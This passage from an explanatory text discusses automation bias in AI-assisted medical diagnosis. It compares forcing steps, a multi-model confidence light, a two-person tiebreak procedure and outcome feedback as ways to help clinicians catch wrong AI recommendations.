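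The table shows results for identifying the ingredient, from 199 participants who each used two of the designs in the study.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

With a forcing step, people followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they were still much less accurate on those meals than people without AI. Many rejected the AI's answer and then chose another wrong ingredient. The averages also imply that people accepted right suggestions slightly less often, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Combining the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions gives a d′ of roughly 0.5 with a forcing step and 0.2 without one. So the steps seem to have made people more sceptical and also better at telling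 right advice from wrong, although they were still poor at this.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

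A doctor who diagnoses every patient before seeing the recommendation also saves no work, which matters more in a clinic than in an experiment. She still needs a way to settle disagreements between her diagnosis and the recommendation. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had already given an answer usually kept it, even when the model's answer was right.

### A warning light from other models

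A reliability signal could save effort by showing physicians which recommendations to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the trial with 44 physicians, all of them had trained in using AI and diagnosed six cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the physicians were assigned to also see its accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case.

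The light was based on how three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. According to the protocol, the light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if the average was 100%, and orange in between. Physicians who had the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

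This is encouraging because the participants were doctors and the software didn't need to explain a learned feature. But the doctors saw the light and the accuracy figure together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The score also covered the whole diagnosis, including the evidence for and against it, so it isn't a detection rate.

The signal may have looked better than it would in practice. Researchers had planted errors in the advice, so GPT-5.1 was partly rating mistakes it had not made. A model might be less likely to detect its own mistakes, and other models trained on similar text might make the same ones.

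Suppose a similar light covers 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and turns red for 15 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. A reviewer who overrides every red recommendation and accepts the rest has a detection rate of 75% and a false override rate of 12.5%, better than any reviewer in the earlier invented example. She does this without looking at any patient, only by trusting the light instead of the machine that made the recommendations.

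The same light could support independent review if it prompted her to look for evidence. She would have 25 cases to examine instead of 100, and could reject a recommendation because of what she found in the record. But she could easily miss the five wrong recommendations without a red light, and might check them even less carefully than before, as the mammogram readers did when the AI marked nothing. A trial could test whether reviewers were judging the evidence or following the light by including wrong recommendations with green lights and right ones with red lights. Reviewers who were judging the evidence would catch some of the wrong ones and accept many of the right ones.

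The second model's training data also matters. In the mammography case, a model trained on the same hospital's records would probably make the same mistake and show a green light. A model trained elsewhere, where nobody used the clinic's template, might estimate the patient's risk at 1.0% instead of 3.1%. The doctor would not know which model was right, but he would have a reason to ask what was unusual about her file.

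### Keeping the judgements separate

Berger and colleagues' procedure, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the model, avoids over-reliance because nobody sees the model's advice. If people are right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

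The first term covers cases in which the first person and the model are both right. The second term covers cases in which the model is wrong and both people are right. The third covers cases in which the first person is wrong, but the second agrees with the model's right answer. If each person is right 70% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, the total is 82.6%, which is higher than for a person or the model alone.

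The procedure is also bad at catching the model's errors, because both people must be right to overrule a wrong model. In this example, that happens only 49% of the time (0.7²), while one person working alone would be right 70% of the time. In the real datasets, people also tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the model. When the first person had disagreed with a wrong model, the second rejected its answer only 47% of the time.

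The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as the tiebreakers, so that they see only the harder cases. A hospital might accept the extra staff time if it wanted the highest overall accuracy. The procedure would be a poor choice for a hospital mainly concerned about a rare, dangerous error by the model. It also doesn't have anyone review the basis of a recommendation, since each person judges only the patient.

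### Learning from outcomes

People might judge recommendations better if they learned which ones had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined this in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed. Only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 worse, on a standardised scale, than the better of the two alone. When people received both, they and the AI did 0.30 better, although the confidence interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

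Feedback may help people learn when an explanation indicates a problem. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study also received feedback after every patient and still believed the labels. However, they had no explanations, and they could not tell from a single outcome whether a label was right because recovery depended partly on chance.

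Medical feedback is usually slower and less complete than the feedback in these experiments. If the extra ultrasound finds no cancer in the woman from the mammography case, her doctor learns almost nothing about the model, because a clear scan was likely whether or not the model was right. The hospital could find the error only by counting cancers separately among women who, like her, went to the clinic only because it was nearby.
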